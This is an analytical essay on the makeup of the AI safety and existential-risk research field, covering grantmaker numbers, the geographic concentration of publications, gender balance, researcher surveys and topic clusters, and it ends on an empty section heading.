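In March 2026, Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers had distributed hundreds of millions of dollars for AI safety in 2025. Hazell expected the amount to pass a billion dollars in 2026. The headcount includes only people who investigate and recommend grants, and adding programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90. Hazell spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it, but people writing about careers in AI safety began to repeat it that spring.

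The amount agrees with Manifund's total for 2025, or $9 million to $19 million per grantmaker. The number of people may already be out of date. By November 2026, Coefficient Giving alone had 43 grant staff on AI-focused teams. Manifund's figures for all the listed funders total 140 FTEs, but these include a share of operations, communications and partnerships staff. Neither count fully covers people who do the work part-time. For example, SFF used twelve part-time recommenders in 2026, and it gives about 40 others budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for faster grants.

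In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2026), who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, argued that a shortage of grantmakers limits how much money is granted. He wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually go unspent for another year. Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through Manifund, was unconvinced. He calculated that there were only about 28 workers for each grantmaker, based on 1,400 workers extrapolated from McAleese's count and 50 grantmakers from Hazell's range. He added that many of those workers need no grant because a company or government employs them.

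A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant number was how many people could work in the field if someone funded them. That seems right for new organisations, since finding founders takes much longer than renewing an old grant. But the writer Scott Alexander, who has made grants for SFF, named five existing organisations that could each absorb another $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that such a group might be waiting for a review, might want money from other funders, or might have uses for the money that fell below Coefficient Giving's bar. Of these, only waiting for a review clearly points to a shortage of grantmakers.

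## Where are the researchers, and how concentrated is the work?

Authors in the United States and Britain, which have about 5% of the world's people, contribute roughly 60% of publications on existential and global catastrophic risk. Many of the most prolific authors work at a few small institutes, and much of the AI safety workforce is in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. The 60% figure comes from searches for English terms, so it probably exaggerates the concentration somewhat.

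### National shares

Jehn and colleagues attribute around 60% of the publications in their review to American and British authors. Authors in Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute substantially. The vast majority of authors live in OECD countries, most of which are rich. Sundaram and Mani got similar results from their Scopus searches.

| Where the authors are | Share of publications |
|---|---|
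| United States and United Kingdom | 64.8% |
| Other European countries | 38.8% |
| Southern and southeast Asia | 3.6% |
| South America | 3.4% |
| Africa | 1.1% |
| Sum | 111.7% |

The sum is above 100% even without Canada, Australia, China or Japan. This happens when a database counts a paper once for each of its authors' countries. A paper by one researcher in Cambridge and another in Berlin adds one to Britain's total and one to Germany's, but only one to the total number of papers. Some of the European papers must therefore also be counted as American or British, although Sundaram and Mani's phrase "a further 38.8%" makes them sound separate.

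The 64.8% may include double-counting. If Sundaram and Mani added the American and British totals, they counted papers with authors in both countries twice, and the share of papers with an author in either country is lower than 64.8%.

Other counting rules can give very different shares. Suppose a field has produced only two papers. Three authors in Britain and one in Kenya wrote the first, and one author in the United States wrote the second.

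| Counting rule | Britain | Kenya | United States | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for every country on a paper | 50% | 50% | 50% | 150% |
| Each paper split equally among its countries | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| One for every author on a paper | 60% | 20% | 20% | 100% |

Carbon Brief, a climate news site, uses the author-based rule to rank climate research institutions, adding up how often each institution's experts appear in author lists. That rule favours places with large teams, whereas counting a paper once per country favours places whose researchers mostly join other people's projects. Under the per-country rule, a paper with one author in Kenya and three in Britain gives both countries equal credit. Africa's 1.1% is therefore already generous.

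The shares in Sundaram and Mani's list add up to 111.7%. Dividing each share by that sum makes them total 100% and gives the United States and Britain 58% of the credit (64.8 ÷ 111.7). Including the countries missing from the list would lower this further. If those countries added 15 percentage points to the sum, for example, the American and British share would be 51%.

Jehn and colleagues don't explain in the main text of their review how they treated papers with authors in several countries, so their 60% could correspond to either the 64.8% or the 58%. The agreement between the two studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams searched for the same two English terms and so must have found many of the same papers.

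The smallest shares depend on very few papers. Sundaram and Mani's Scopus searches found between 455 and 586 different papers, so Africa's 1.1% is only five or six papers, though the continent has nearly a fifth of the world's population. South America's 3.4% is 15 to 20 papers. A single special issue could double Africa's share, but only to about 2%.

### How English-language searches affect the shares

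Sundaram and Mani analysed only English-language literature. Jehn and colleagues didn't restrict the language but searched for English terms, so an article in another language can match if it has an English abstract that uses one of those terms. A paper that refers only to "riesgos catastróficos globales", Spanish for "global catastrophic risks", would match neither search. A think tank that works on Latin American perspectives has that phrase as its name, so the searches could easily miss papers by people who clearly belong to the field.

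Researchers in other countries may also use different terms when they write in English. Kyoto University has a Graduate School of Advanced Integrated Studies in Human Survivability, and a paper that used "human survivability" instead of "existential risk" wouldn't match either.

Missing digital identifiers (DOIs) are another source of bias, and they already keep news articles and blogs out of OpenAlex. *Coverage and Quality of OpenAlex Funding Data*, a comparison of three databases, warns that leaving out items without DOIs can exclude publications from developing countries, because access to DOI registration is unequal. If OpenAlex also misses journal articles for this reason, they will come disproportionately from poorer countries.

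These biases all raise the measured American and British share, which is about 60% of the papers that searches find. For every 100 papers found, a search would have to miss 20 papers, all from other countries, for the true share to be 50%, and 100 for it to be 30%. Some of the missing work is also American or British, including many nuclear-winter studies and posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, and counting it would raise the share. The share for work in all languages is probably below 60%, but it would be far below half only if searches have missed a large body of work from other countries.

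### Are there dedicated institutes in Asia and Africa?

Sundaram and Mani write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on existential or global catastrophic risk. Their appendix contradicts this for Asia. It lists four university institutes mainly dedicated to these risks: the Cambridge centre, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Kyoto graduate school and the Centre for Philosophy and the Future of Humanity at Peking University in Beijing. The Oxford institute has closed, and two of the other three are in Asia.

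Sundaram and Mani's text and appendix can't both be right about the two Asian institutions. The text might be right if "explicitly" means that an institution has one of the field's terms in its name, since neither Asian institution does. But that test would also exclude the Future of Humanity Institute, which was dedicated to existential risk. A better defence is that a graduate school of human survivability or a centre for philosophy may have a much broader programme than the Cambridge centre. If so, both belong in the appendix's next category, for university institutes where existential risk is one focus among others.

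The claim is better supported for Africa. Only one institution in the appendix has an African name, the African Centre for Disaster Studies, and it appears in a general list of independent institutes and think tanks. That list also includes the World Economic Forum, so being on it doesn't show that an organisation is dedicated to existential risk.

The correction doesn't change much, even for Asia. The appendix lists 18 university institutes where existential risk is the main subject or one focus. Eleven are in the United States, two in Britain, three elsewhere in Europe and two in Asia. The United States and Britain together have 72% of the institutes, a larger share than they have of publications. But the people who compiled the list work in Cambridge and may know less about institutes in Seoul or Nairobi. McAleese's readers similarly complained that the AI safety count left out Chinese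 groups.

### Concentration in institutes and cities

According to Jehn and colleagues, many of the most prolific authors are at four institutions: the Cambridge centre, the former Oxford institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. They consider this unsurprising because these organisations focus most explicitly on the subject.

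OpenAlex mainly records universities, so the review's breakdown by institution can't separate the Cambridge centre or the Oxford institute from the rest of its university. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and ALLFED don't belong to a university, so a paper by one of their researchers may appear under a co-author's university, under another institution where the researcher holds a post, or not at all.

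The best available substitute is the TERRA-based ranking in *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles* (Jehn, 2023), which also gives each researcher's main affiliation. Nine of the 25 were at four institutions: four at ALLFED, three at the Oxford institute, and one each at the Cambridge centre and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The other 16 were mostly at universities and scientific centres, including NASA's Ames Research Center and the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade.

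Jehn also ranked organisations by adding up the paper counts of each one's researchers. This exaggerates concentration, because a paper by three ALLFED researchers counts three times. It can also rank an institution highly because of one productive person. The University of Louisville came fifth, apparently because of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy alone. A reader suggested dividing the credit for each paper by its number of authors, and Jehn agreed that another method would probably be better next time.

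McAleese's 2025 count of AI safety staff is the most useful evidence on which cities they work in. Six of the organisations it covers have their headquarters around San Francisco Bay: Anthropic, METR, OpenAI, the training programme MATS, FAR.AI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Together they have 141 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Three others, the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, are based in London and have 120. These nine organisations make up nearly a quarter of the 1,100 FTEs. The two areas' full share must be larger unless many of these staff work elsewhere, because the nine exclude other local groups, such as Redwood Research in Berkeley. Some staff do work elsewhere, since Google DeepMind has researchers in several countries.

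University institutes are more scattered. No metropolitan area has more than two of the 18 in Sundaram and Mani's appendix. The San Francisco area has Stanford and Berkeley, and the Boston area has Harvard and MIT. This count treats a large climate programme at MIT the same as a small centre elsewhere. Still, it suggests that the concentration in two cities is more a feature of AI safety, where companies and their spin-offs employ many of the staff, than of existential-risk research in general.

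### How much do a few authors write?

In Jehn and colleagues' data, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and David Denkenberger of ALLFED have published the most. Many of the leading authors write about food security after catastrophes. The main exceptions are Baum and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who have both written much of the literature on the field's basic concepts.

To find out whether a few people dominate a topic, Jehn and colleagues compared the number of different authors in each cluster with the number of documents. Fifty papers with four authors each could be the work of 200 people who wrote one paper each, or of 40 people who wrote five each on average. They found that a small group of authors publishes most of the documents in two of the ten clusters, foundations and especially food security and resilience. The other eight, including the large cluster on AI,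 show no such pattern.

Concentration also looks modest in TERRA, which includes more work by people outside the field's institutes. Bostrom came fourth in Jehn's ranking with 15 papers, so the 22 people in fourth to twenty-fifth place had at most 330 between them. By 2018, TERRA already contained 2,313 papers that at least one volunteer considered relevant. Even if none of the 22 ever wrote together, they accounted for at most 14% of that number, and for less of the 2023 list if it had grown. Adding the top three would raise the share somewhat, but most papers in TERRA come from people far from the top of the ranking.

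Jehn's list gives some support to the objection that such rankings mostly reflect how people format and tag research. The 25 people on it include at least five climate or planetary scientists, such as Alan Robock and Owen Toon. They are included because TERRA's volunteers judged their work on the effects of nuclear war, volcanoes or asteroid impacts to be relevant. A count limited to papers that use the field's own terms would probably omit some of them.

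The ranking still contains useful information despite this objection. Baum and Denkenberger also came first and second in Jehn's ranking, although TERRA and the OpenAlex review used different databases and inclusion rules. Ćirković is prominent in both too. Tagging alone seems unlikely to explain this match. Both lists are biased towards people who publish in journals, so they are better evidence of who writes the most academic papers than of who does the most work. Small differences in rank mean very little, especially since Jehn had to simplify the names to count them.

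Another objection is that the number of papers doesn't measure their quality or influence. Jehn originally called the post a list of the "top 25 existential risk researchers" but changed the title after a reader complained. Other readers argued that a few works have most of the impact, and one thought that several people on the list published many mediocre papers. A referee of Jehn and colleagues' review likewise thought it was more relevant to know which works were most influential than who was most prolific.

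The published review uses citations and OpenAlex's relevance scores as rough measures of influence. The most prominent works are Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 volume he edited with Ćirković, and *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. The review concludes that Bostrom, Ćirković and Ord are the most influential researchers in the field so far, though Ord isn't among the 25 most prolific authors. Influence therefore seems even more concentrated than output, and two of the three worked at the same Oxford institute. But citation counts favour older works and general introductions, so they may understate the influence of more recent or more technical research.

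### The costs and benefits of concentration

Jehn and colleagues argue that having so few institutions makes it hard for people outside the United States and Britain to enter the field. The conferences they mention, at Stanford and Cambridge, are hard for the same people to attend. A student in Lagos, for example, would need a visa and an expensive flight. Their review also suggests that many governments lack direct access to expertise on global catastrophes, which makes them less likely to use the research in their planning.

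For food and infrastructure, I think the more important drawback of this concentration is its effect on planning, because preparation depends on local conditions. The food-security cluster includes several studies by Boyd and Wilson, who are based in New Zealand, on how island nations would cope after a catastrophe. They have examined New Zealand in particular detail, including its farms' dependence on imported fuel. A country without such researchers may never get a study of its own crops, reserves and ports. Local knowledge probably matters less for defining existential risk or explaining how a neural network produces an answer.

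Cremer and Kemp argue instead that the field's dominant outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", does not represent what most people value. They find this especially troubling in a field that claims to speak for humanity. If researchers define a catastrophe by the loss of what they themselves value, they may recommend policies that most of the people affected would reject.

Geography is only a rough guide to how much researchers' outlooks differ. Two researchers in Oxford can disagree about ethics more than one in Oxford and one in Beijing, and a new institute in Nairobi could adopt its funders' outlook. Cremer was at the Oxford institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre when they wrote their critique, so the main institutes have at least produced some dissent. Researchers at a workshop run by the same two institutes in May 2023 drew up the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential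 Risk Studies*, which calls for a diversity of methods and perspectives and acknowledges that the field doesn't yet have it. Both examples come from inside the established centres, so they don't show what people elsewhere would have added.

Concentration also makes the research fragile. One of the four institutions that Jehn and colleagues single out, the one in Oxford, has closed. In 2025, a commenter on their forum summary reported that ALLFED was having to cut a large part of its programmes as donors moved their money to AI. A small group, many of them at ALLFED, writes most of the papers on food security, so losing that one organisation could set back the whole topic. Losing a climate or AI group of the same size would do much less damage to research on those subjects.

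Concentration may benefit a small field by keeping its members near one another. Jehn and colleagues concede in passing that having a small set of organisations makes it easier for researchers to come together. If the 150 or so papers in 2023 had come equally from 50 countries, each country would have produced about three, hardly enough to support a seminar or give a doctoral student a choice of supervisors. Proximity may matter even more when a field has no journal of its own and much of its work circulates informally, because researchers often have to know someone to find out what others are doing. But this reliance on personal contacts also shuts out people who live elsewhere.

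Working near other researchers plausibly helps, but there is little direct evidence of how much. The benefit of concentrating a field in one place should shrink as the field grows, because a group of ten researchers may be large enough to get most of the day-to-day advantages. A second group of ten in another country would then lose little by being far from the first. AI safety probably became large enough for this some time ago. In food security and nuclear war, one or two groups produce much of the work that uses the field's terms, so splitting an existing team between countries could do more harm than good.

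Jehn and colleagues recommend funding regional research hubs and researchers outside the countries that now produce most of the work. Hubs would let people work close together without all moving to the same few places, and they wouldn't need to be large. If Africa still produces 1.1% of the literature, that is fewer than two of the field's 150 papers a year. A hub of five people who each wrote one paper a year would more than triple the continent's output.

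## What is the gender and social makeup of the field?

The field is narrow socially as well as geographically. About three-quarters of the authors covered by Jehn and colleagues' review are men, including all ten of the most prolific. No survey seems to cover the age, ethnicity, education or politics of existential-risk researchers as a whole. Existing surveys cover either AI safety researchers, who are mostly young men, or effective altruists, many of whom work on something else.

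### Women's share of authors

Jehn and colleagues found that the gender balance differs widely between subjects. Men make up around 85% of authors in the cluster on food security and resilience, and the clusters on foundations, AI and risk management are also heavily male. Only the pandemic and biotechnology clusters come close to equal numbers of men and women.

The overall figure of 75% men therefore depends on which papers are counted as part of the field. Many authors in the pandemic cluster, for example, probably see themselves as working in public health. If the two balanced clusters accounted for a fifth of all authors, and half of those were women, women would make up about 19% of the remaining authors, compared with 25% overall.

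Jehn and colleagues inferred gender with gender-guesser, a program that looks up each first name in a list and labels it male, female, mostly male, mostly female, androgynous or unknown. It can't identify non-binary people, and it can't classify an author whose first name appears only as an initial. Some names are also ambiguous without a country. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany.

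Many names from East and South Asia are even harder to classify. Chinese characters often suggest a person's gender, but several characters can share one spelling in the Latin alphabet, so an author called Wei could be a man or a woman. Sikh names such as Harpreet are common among both men and women. The main text of the review doesn't give an error rate for these or any other names, or the number of authors the program failed to classify.

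Jehn and colleagues argue that mistakes about individuals aren't a problem because they report only totals. But the mistakes don't fully cancel out when one group is much larger than the other. If the program mislabelled 5% of the men and 5% of the women, a true male share of 78% would appear as 75%. Unclassified names could have the opposite effect. If the program left out a fifth of all authors, and half of those were women, the true share of women would be 30%. Errors of this size would not change the basic finding.

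It is also unclear whether the review counts someone with ten papers once or ten times. If it counts every authorship, prolific men raise the male share, and women make up more than a quarter of individual authors.

### Prolific authors and institute staff

Jehn's 2023 ranking of the 25 people with the most papers in TERRA included one woman. A reader responded with a quick count of women on the web pages of four organisations.

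| Staff counted | Women | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), AI and biosecurity teams | 1 | 11 | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, AI governance and existential security teams | 4 | 18 | 22% |
| Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, research staff | 2 | 12 | 17% |
| Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, research staff | 5 | 28 | 18% |
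| All four | 12 | 69 | 17% |

The figures for single organisations mean little, since replacing one man with a woman would have doubled Open Philanthropy's share of women. The combined figure of 17% is more useful, but it depends on whom the reader counted as a researcher. At the Cambridge centre, 12 of the 35 full-time staff (34%) were women. If the reader's counts are right, all seven non-research staff were women.

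The reader also counted 15 women among 44 current and former researchers at Cambridge, which means ten of the 16 former researchers were women. Women may have left at a higher rate than men, or the centre may once have employed a larger share of women and lost men and women at about the same rate.

The three kinds of count give different shares because they cover different people. An epidemiologist who uses "existential risk" once can count as an author but won't be on a list of the most prolific authors or on an institute's staff page. The prolific authors come mainly from foundations and food security, two of the more male clusters. Publishing that many papers also takes years, so a ranking partly reflects who was in the field a decade ago. Staff pages include people who rarely publish, and Open Philanthropy's staff award grants. Another reader thought that 10% to 20% matched the people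 they cite and talk to about technical questions, and that the ranking's 4% was too low.

### Could chance explain the rankings?

If a quarter of authors are women and gender has no effect on output, the chance that a top ten is all men is (3/4)^10, or 5.6%. The chance that a top 25 includes at most one woman is (3/4)^25 + 25 × (1/4) × (3/4)^24, or 0.7%. Jehn called the second result very unlikely to be due to chance, which is right under these assumptions. Both probabilities change considerably with the share of women in the pool.

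| Women's share of the pool | Chance of no woman in a top ten | Chance of at most one in a top 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| 15% | 19.7% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 27.1% |

The 15% row may be the fairest comparison for the top ten, because many of those authors write about food security, where about 15% of authors are women. At that share, a top ten without women would be unsurprising. The ranking could arise even if men and women were equally productive, though the high male share in food security would still need explaining.

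The calculation also treats the ten places as independent draws, although several of these authors work together and share papers. If the ten behaved like five independent draws from a pool that is a quarter women, the chance of no women would be 24%. Multiplying the 5.6% by the 0.7% would also be wrong, because some people are on both lists.

The database behind the ranking is also incomplete. The critic who noticed Ajeya Cotra's absence thought the ranking was weak evidence about gender. If two women whose work the database had missed replaced two of the men, the list would have three women. The chance of three or fewer women is about 10%, compared with 0.7% for one or none. But the database must also miss papers by men, so correcting it might not change the balance.

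Ruling out chance would not identify a cause. Women may have entered the field later, left sooner, received fewer invitations to join projects or done more work that doesn't end in a journal article. One reader suggested that men might be more inclined to publish many mediocre papers, but Jehn replied that there seemed to be no evidence for this. A better test would compare men and women who began publishing in the same year and on the same subject.

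Jehn and colleagues suggest likely causes but don't test them. One is the shortage of women in the fields existential-risk research grew out of, including philosophy and parts of science and engineering. Others are biased professional networks, stereotypes about technical expertise, the difficulty of combining research with family life, and a lack of women in senior posts. The first best fits the differences between clusters, since the pandemic and biotechnology clusters draw on subjects with more women, but it doesn't easily explain why women would leave after joining.

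### Surveys of AI safety researchers

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 alignment researchers. Men made up 84% of the sample and outnumbered women about nine to one, which implies that roughly 9% were women and 7% gave another answer or none. For comparison, women took 26% of new AI jobs in 2025, according to HR Brew's *Women hold just 1 in 4 AI roles, LinkedIn finds*. Most survey respondents were under 30. About 55% called themselves progressive, and only four called themselves conservative.

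AE Studio, the company that ran the survey, recruited nearly everyone through a post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. Nobody knows how many eligible people saw the post, so the response rate can't be calculated. The company promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent and lists $3,720 in donations. That is enough for 93 people, so some of the 125 respondents may not have met its criteria.

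The sample probably contains too many newcomers. About 60% had been involved for less than two years, yet 18% said they led or helped to lead an organisation, which suggests many of these organisations were tiny. Respondents who named their employers included people from OpenAI and Anthropic, but nobody named Google DeepMind or Britain's AI Security Institute. Senior company researchers and academics who don't read LessWrong are most likely to be missing.

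Figures from MATS, a research training programme, suggest that the gender balance depends on seniority. In its winter 2023–24 round, there were 4 men for every woman among participants and 12 among mentors. Among applicants, the ratio fell from 4.6 in that round to 2.6 for summer 2024. The field may be becoming less male, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend, and the AE Studio survey showed no major difference in gender balance by length of experience. Among 719 later MATS applicants who gave their gender, men leaned most towards interpretability and women towards AI governance.

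Respondents to the AE Studio survey generally didn't think alignment research was on track to succeed, and about two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. They overestimated how much their colleagues valued high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated how much colleagues valued hard work and the ability to collaborate. If outsiders have the same impression, it could put off capable people who don't think of themselves as brilliant.

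A more senior group answered a survey in February 2026, before an invitation-only meeting on existential risk. The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Forty-three wanted the field to do more about people using AI to seize power.

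One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of views, and had circulated essays arguing for the same priority. An organiser agreed that the essays had some effect but thought it was small, because many people had probably answered before reading them. The choice of guests is a more serious problem, because people who think existential risk is negligible are unlikely to attend such a meeting. The 25% therefore can't be taken to represent expert opinion in general.

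### Surveys of effective altruists

Effective altruists are easier to survey than existential-risk researchers, and a 2024 survey of them had 2,078 respondents. Many of them work on global poverty or animal welfare, or only donate. The two groups overlap, but the table shows why one is a poor substitute for the other.

| | Alignment researchers, 2024 | Effective altruists, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | About 125 | 2,078 |
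| Men | 84% | 69% |
| Women | About 9% | 26% |
| Age | Most under 30 | Median 31 |
| Politics | 55% progressive, 3% conservative | 70% left-leaning, 4.5% right-leaning |
| White | – | 75% |
| Attended one of the world's top 25 universities | – | About 30% of those who named a university |

The survey of effective altruists has no response rate either, because nobody knows how many there are. It probably misses people who are less committed. About 40% fewer people answered the gender question than in 2022, so small changes between the two years could simply reflect who took part.

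AE Studio also surveyed effective altruists. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports about 375 people across the two samples, which leaves about 250 effective altruists. Among them, men outnumbered women by only about two to one. Because the same company ran both surveys in the same month, the difference probably reflects something about alignment research or the disciplines that feed it, and not just the survey method.

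Research attracts men more than women even within effective altruism. In the larger survey, 20% of men and 14% of women named research as their main way of having an impact. Women would therefore be about a fifth of the researchers in that sample, close to the 17% on the four staff pages. But the survey doesn't separate research on existential risk from research on malaria or farm animals.

### Does a narrow membership distort how the field judges risk?

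Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's makeup affects its conclusions. Nobody has observed human extinction, so researchers who estimate its probability have to imagine how it might happen, and their answers partly reflect their own preferences and biases. Cremer and Kemp think this is why leading texts rank AI above climate change, for which there is far more evidence. If most researchers have similar backgrounds, they may make similar mistakes and fail to notice them.

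Values matter as well as probabilities. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to stop individuals from using very destructive technologies. Some people would accept that to prevent a catastrophe, while others would consider the surveillance itself catastrophic. Cremer and Kemp say it is risky for a whole field to rely on one unusual moral view when so much is uncertain, though they don't claim that such a view must be wrong.

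They describe the field as fairly uniform in income, class, age, ethnicity, gender and religion, and say that analytic moral philosophers dominate its highest levels. Their evidence about membership is mostly indirect, because the surveys they cite cover other groups. In one, less than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right. In another, 90% of 760 members of a transhumanist association were men.

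Cremer and Kemp cite a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page to show that diversity improves judgement. Each problem-solver in the model has a set of methods for finding a better answer. The best individuals tend to have similar methods, so they get stuck on the same answer. A more varied group can do better even if its members are individually weaker, because when one member gets stuck, another can usually improve the answer. The political theorist Hélène Landemore builds on the model to argue that inclusive democracies should make better decisions than a wise few.

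A similar effect appears when people average their estimates. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 10%. Three like-minded researchers all estimate 20%, while three others estimate 0%, 5% and 25%. Both groups' members are wrong by ten percentage points on average, but the second group's average estimate is exactly right because its errors cancel. If the second group had said 15%, 25% and 35%, all too high, its average would have been 25%, worse than the first group's 20%. Variety helps mainly when people err in different directions.

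That makes the argument harder to apply to this field. People usually join it because they are already worried about these risks, so recruiting more women, older people or conservatives who share that worry might barely change the average risk estimate. Hong and Page's model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing and can recognise a better answer when someone finds it. Existential-risk researchers disagree about what counts as a good future, and they can't check an estimate of the chance of extinction.

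There is only weak evidence that a change in gender balance would change the field's views. Berg and colleagues report that men and women in alignment research disagree about some basic questions, including whether the work requires an engineering background. But their sample of 125 had nine men for every woman, which means only about 12 women, so a few different answers could remove the disagreement. Estimates of the risk in the 2026 survey ranged from 5% to 95%, which shows that even a fairly select group can disagree widely about its size.

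Cremer and Kemp anticipate another objection, that scholars are free to explore unusual ideas because they don't make policy. They reply that existential-risk scholars seek influence and already have some, for example through a report by the UN Secretary-General and advice to the British government. In the 2024 reprint, Cremer and Kemp also object that the field's dominant approach suits elites who contribute to existential risk.

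Their argument seems stronger for setting policy than for estimating probabilities. A wider range of people is likely to notice harms that a narrow group would overlook, and those who would suffer the harms have a claim to be heard. It is much less clear that a socially representative group would estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe more accurately.

A varied membership helps only if people also feel able to disagree. Cremer and Kemp say that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over their paper, including whether it would cost them and their institutes funding. This is one side's account, and one person who replied offered to fund further criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, which suggests that at least some people with money welcomed it.

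### Proposed remedies

Jehn and colleagues recommend mentoring, closer links with fields that have a better gender balance, and research into why the field lacks diversity. Short, who interviewed women in alignment research and effective altruism, proposed a programme to support women who might otherwise leave. Critics questioned the small studies cited in the proposal. Short replied that she had based the proposal mainly on the interviews and regretted giving the studies so much emphasis.

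*Bridging EA's Gender Gap* collects ideas from 60 people in effective altruism. The ideas include encouraging women directly to apply for jobs and conferences, training group leaders, and making men aware of how women experience sexual advances in professional settings. Some participants wanted a rule that women could ask men out but men couldn't ask women. The paper doesn't test whether these ideas work.

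Cremer and Kemp's main remedy is to give the public a say, regardless of who joins the field. They want surveys and citizens' assemblies to find out which futures people want and which risks they would accept, and they want ordinary citizens to approve policies before governments adopt them. This would bring in people who had no prior interest in existential risk, which recruitment alone can't do. It would be slow, though, and hard to organise worldwide.

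Selection is the easiest stage to test. MATS introduced a central, partly blinded review of applications for its summer 2026 cohort. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares gender and race across four cohorts. This comparison can't isolate the effect of blinding, because central review began at the same time and the applicants differ each year. Randomly assigning applications to blinded or ordinary review would give a clearer answer.

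However, most women may drop out at stages other than selection. Counting only men and women, women were about 18% of MATS applicants in winter 2023–24, 20% of participants and 8% of mentors. These figures suggest that attracting more women and keeping them until they are senior would probably raise their share more than changing how the programme selects applicants.

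## Which disciplines and which risks does the field study?

About a quarter of each year's publications on existential and global catastrophic risk focus on AI, and almost as many focus on climate change. Nuclear war, asteroid impacts and ecosystem collapse hardly appear, mostly because the people who study them belong to older fields and don't use the terms that Jehn and colleagues searched for. Much of the technical work on AI safety is missing from their results for a similar reason.

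### The ten clusters

The 1,105 documents in the main review fall into ten clusters of works that cite much of the same literature. The cluster names in the table come from Jehn and colleagues, and the disciplines are inferred from the works they describe.

| Cluster | Typical subjects | Main disciplines |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, ways to estimate rare risks, duties to future generations, space settlement | Philosophy, risk analysis |
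| Artificial intelligence | Types of AI catastrophe, nearer-term harms, the moral status of digital minds | Philosophy, computer science, law |
| Climate change | Routes from warming to catastrophe, conflict, dangers of emergency cooling | Climate science, security studies |
| Governance | Solar geoengineering, treaties, regulation of innovation | Law, political science |
| Pandemics | COVID-19, past epidemics, public attitudes to risk | Public health, history, sociology |
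| Transhumanism | Biological enhancement of people's moral behaviour, longer lives | Bioethics |
| Global resilience and food security | Food production without sunlight or electricity, island refuges | Engineering, food science, volcanology |
| Risk management and mitigation | Interacting disasters, supply chains, infrastructure | Economics, management, engineering |
| Reasoning and risk | Cognitive biases, science fiction, unpredictable events | Psychology, communication |
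| Emerging biotechnologies | Synthetic biology, artificial life | Biology, technology policy |

A quarter of 1,105 is about 275 documents on AI. If climate change has slightly fewer, the other eight clusters average about 70 each.

The cluster names describe their contents only loosely. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, is the most common theme in the governance cluster but could just as well count as climate research. The AI cluster includes papers arguing that the danger is overstated, and others on whether an AI system could be a legal person. Ord's *The Precipice*, which surveys all the main risks, is grouped with the papers on food.

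Transhumanism, the idea of using science to overcome human limits such as ageing and disease, is not itself a risk. Jehn and colleagues kept the cluster because many of its papers discuss human extinction or AI, and because several early researchers in the field, including Bostrom, had ties to transhumanism.

### How the clusters are linked

The foundations cluster shares the most references with the climate change and AI clusters. Jehn and colleagues attribute the link with AI to the interests of the field's early scholars, who often cited work on AI when they wrote about existential risk in general. The link with climate change probably exists because some of the foundational works are about the environment, such as Baum and Handoh's attempt to combine global catastrophic risk with planetary boundaries, the limits beyond which environmental change becomes dangerous. The climate cluster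 also shares references fairly evenly with all the others.

The field's foundational texts directly inspired its research on food security, whereas in most disciplines people who were already studying a subject took up existential risk as a side topic. The food-security cluster appeared only in 2015, when Denkenberger and Pearce compared the cost-effectiveness of foods that people could produce after a catastrophe, and Baum and others mapped ways to make the food supply more resilient. Most of the cluster's later papers build on one or both of these papers. The cluster is the clearest case of the field creating its own technical subject, which helps explain why so few authors write most of the papers.

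The field has moved from general discussion to specific risks. The foundations and governance clusters made up a larger share of the literature from 2000 to 2010 than afterwards. Since then, the proportions have stayed fairly similar, apart from a steady decline in governance, the arrival of food security as a topic and a jump in pandemic research in 2020.

Jehn and colleagues attribute the prominence of AI to the field's history. One referee of their draft called this potentially misleading, because Bostrom's 2002 paper has only one paragraph on AI and the 2008 book only one chapter, with much more on nuclear and natural risks. The referee thought the focus on AI came later, as people studied the subject more. In the published version, Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that the 2002 paper mentions AI only in passing, but maintain that much of the early work gave AI major attention and that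 this has "intensified over time".

The two accounts differ mainly over what counts as early. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the dangers of AI, has more citations than any of the field's general works and came out when the field was still publishing very little. The claim that attention to AI has intensified is harder to reconcile with the cluster proportions, which have barely changed since 2010. It could still be true if papers in the other clusters discuss AI more than they used to, and nearly all of those clusters discuss it to some extent.

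### Why nuclear war and asteroids are missing

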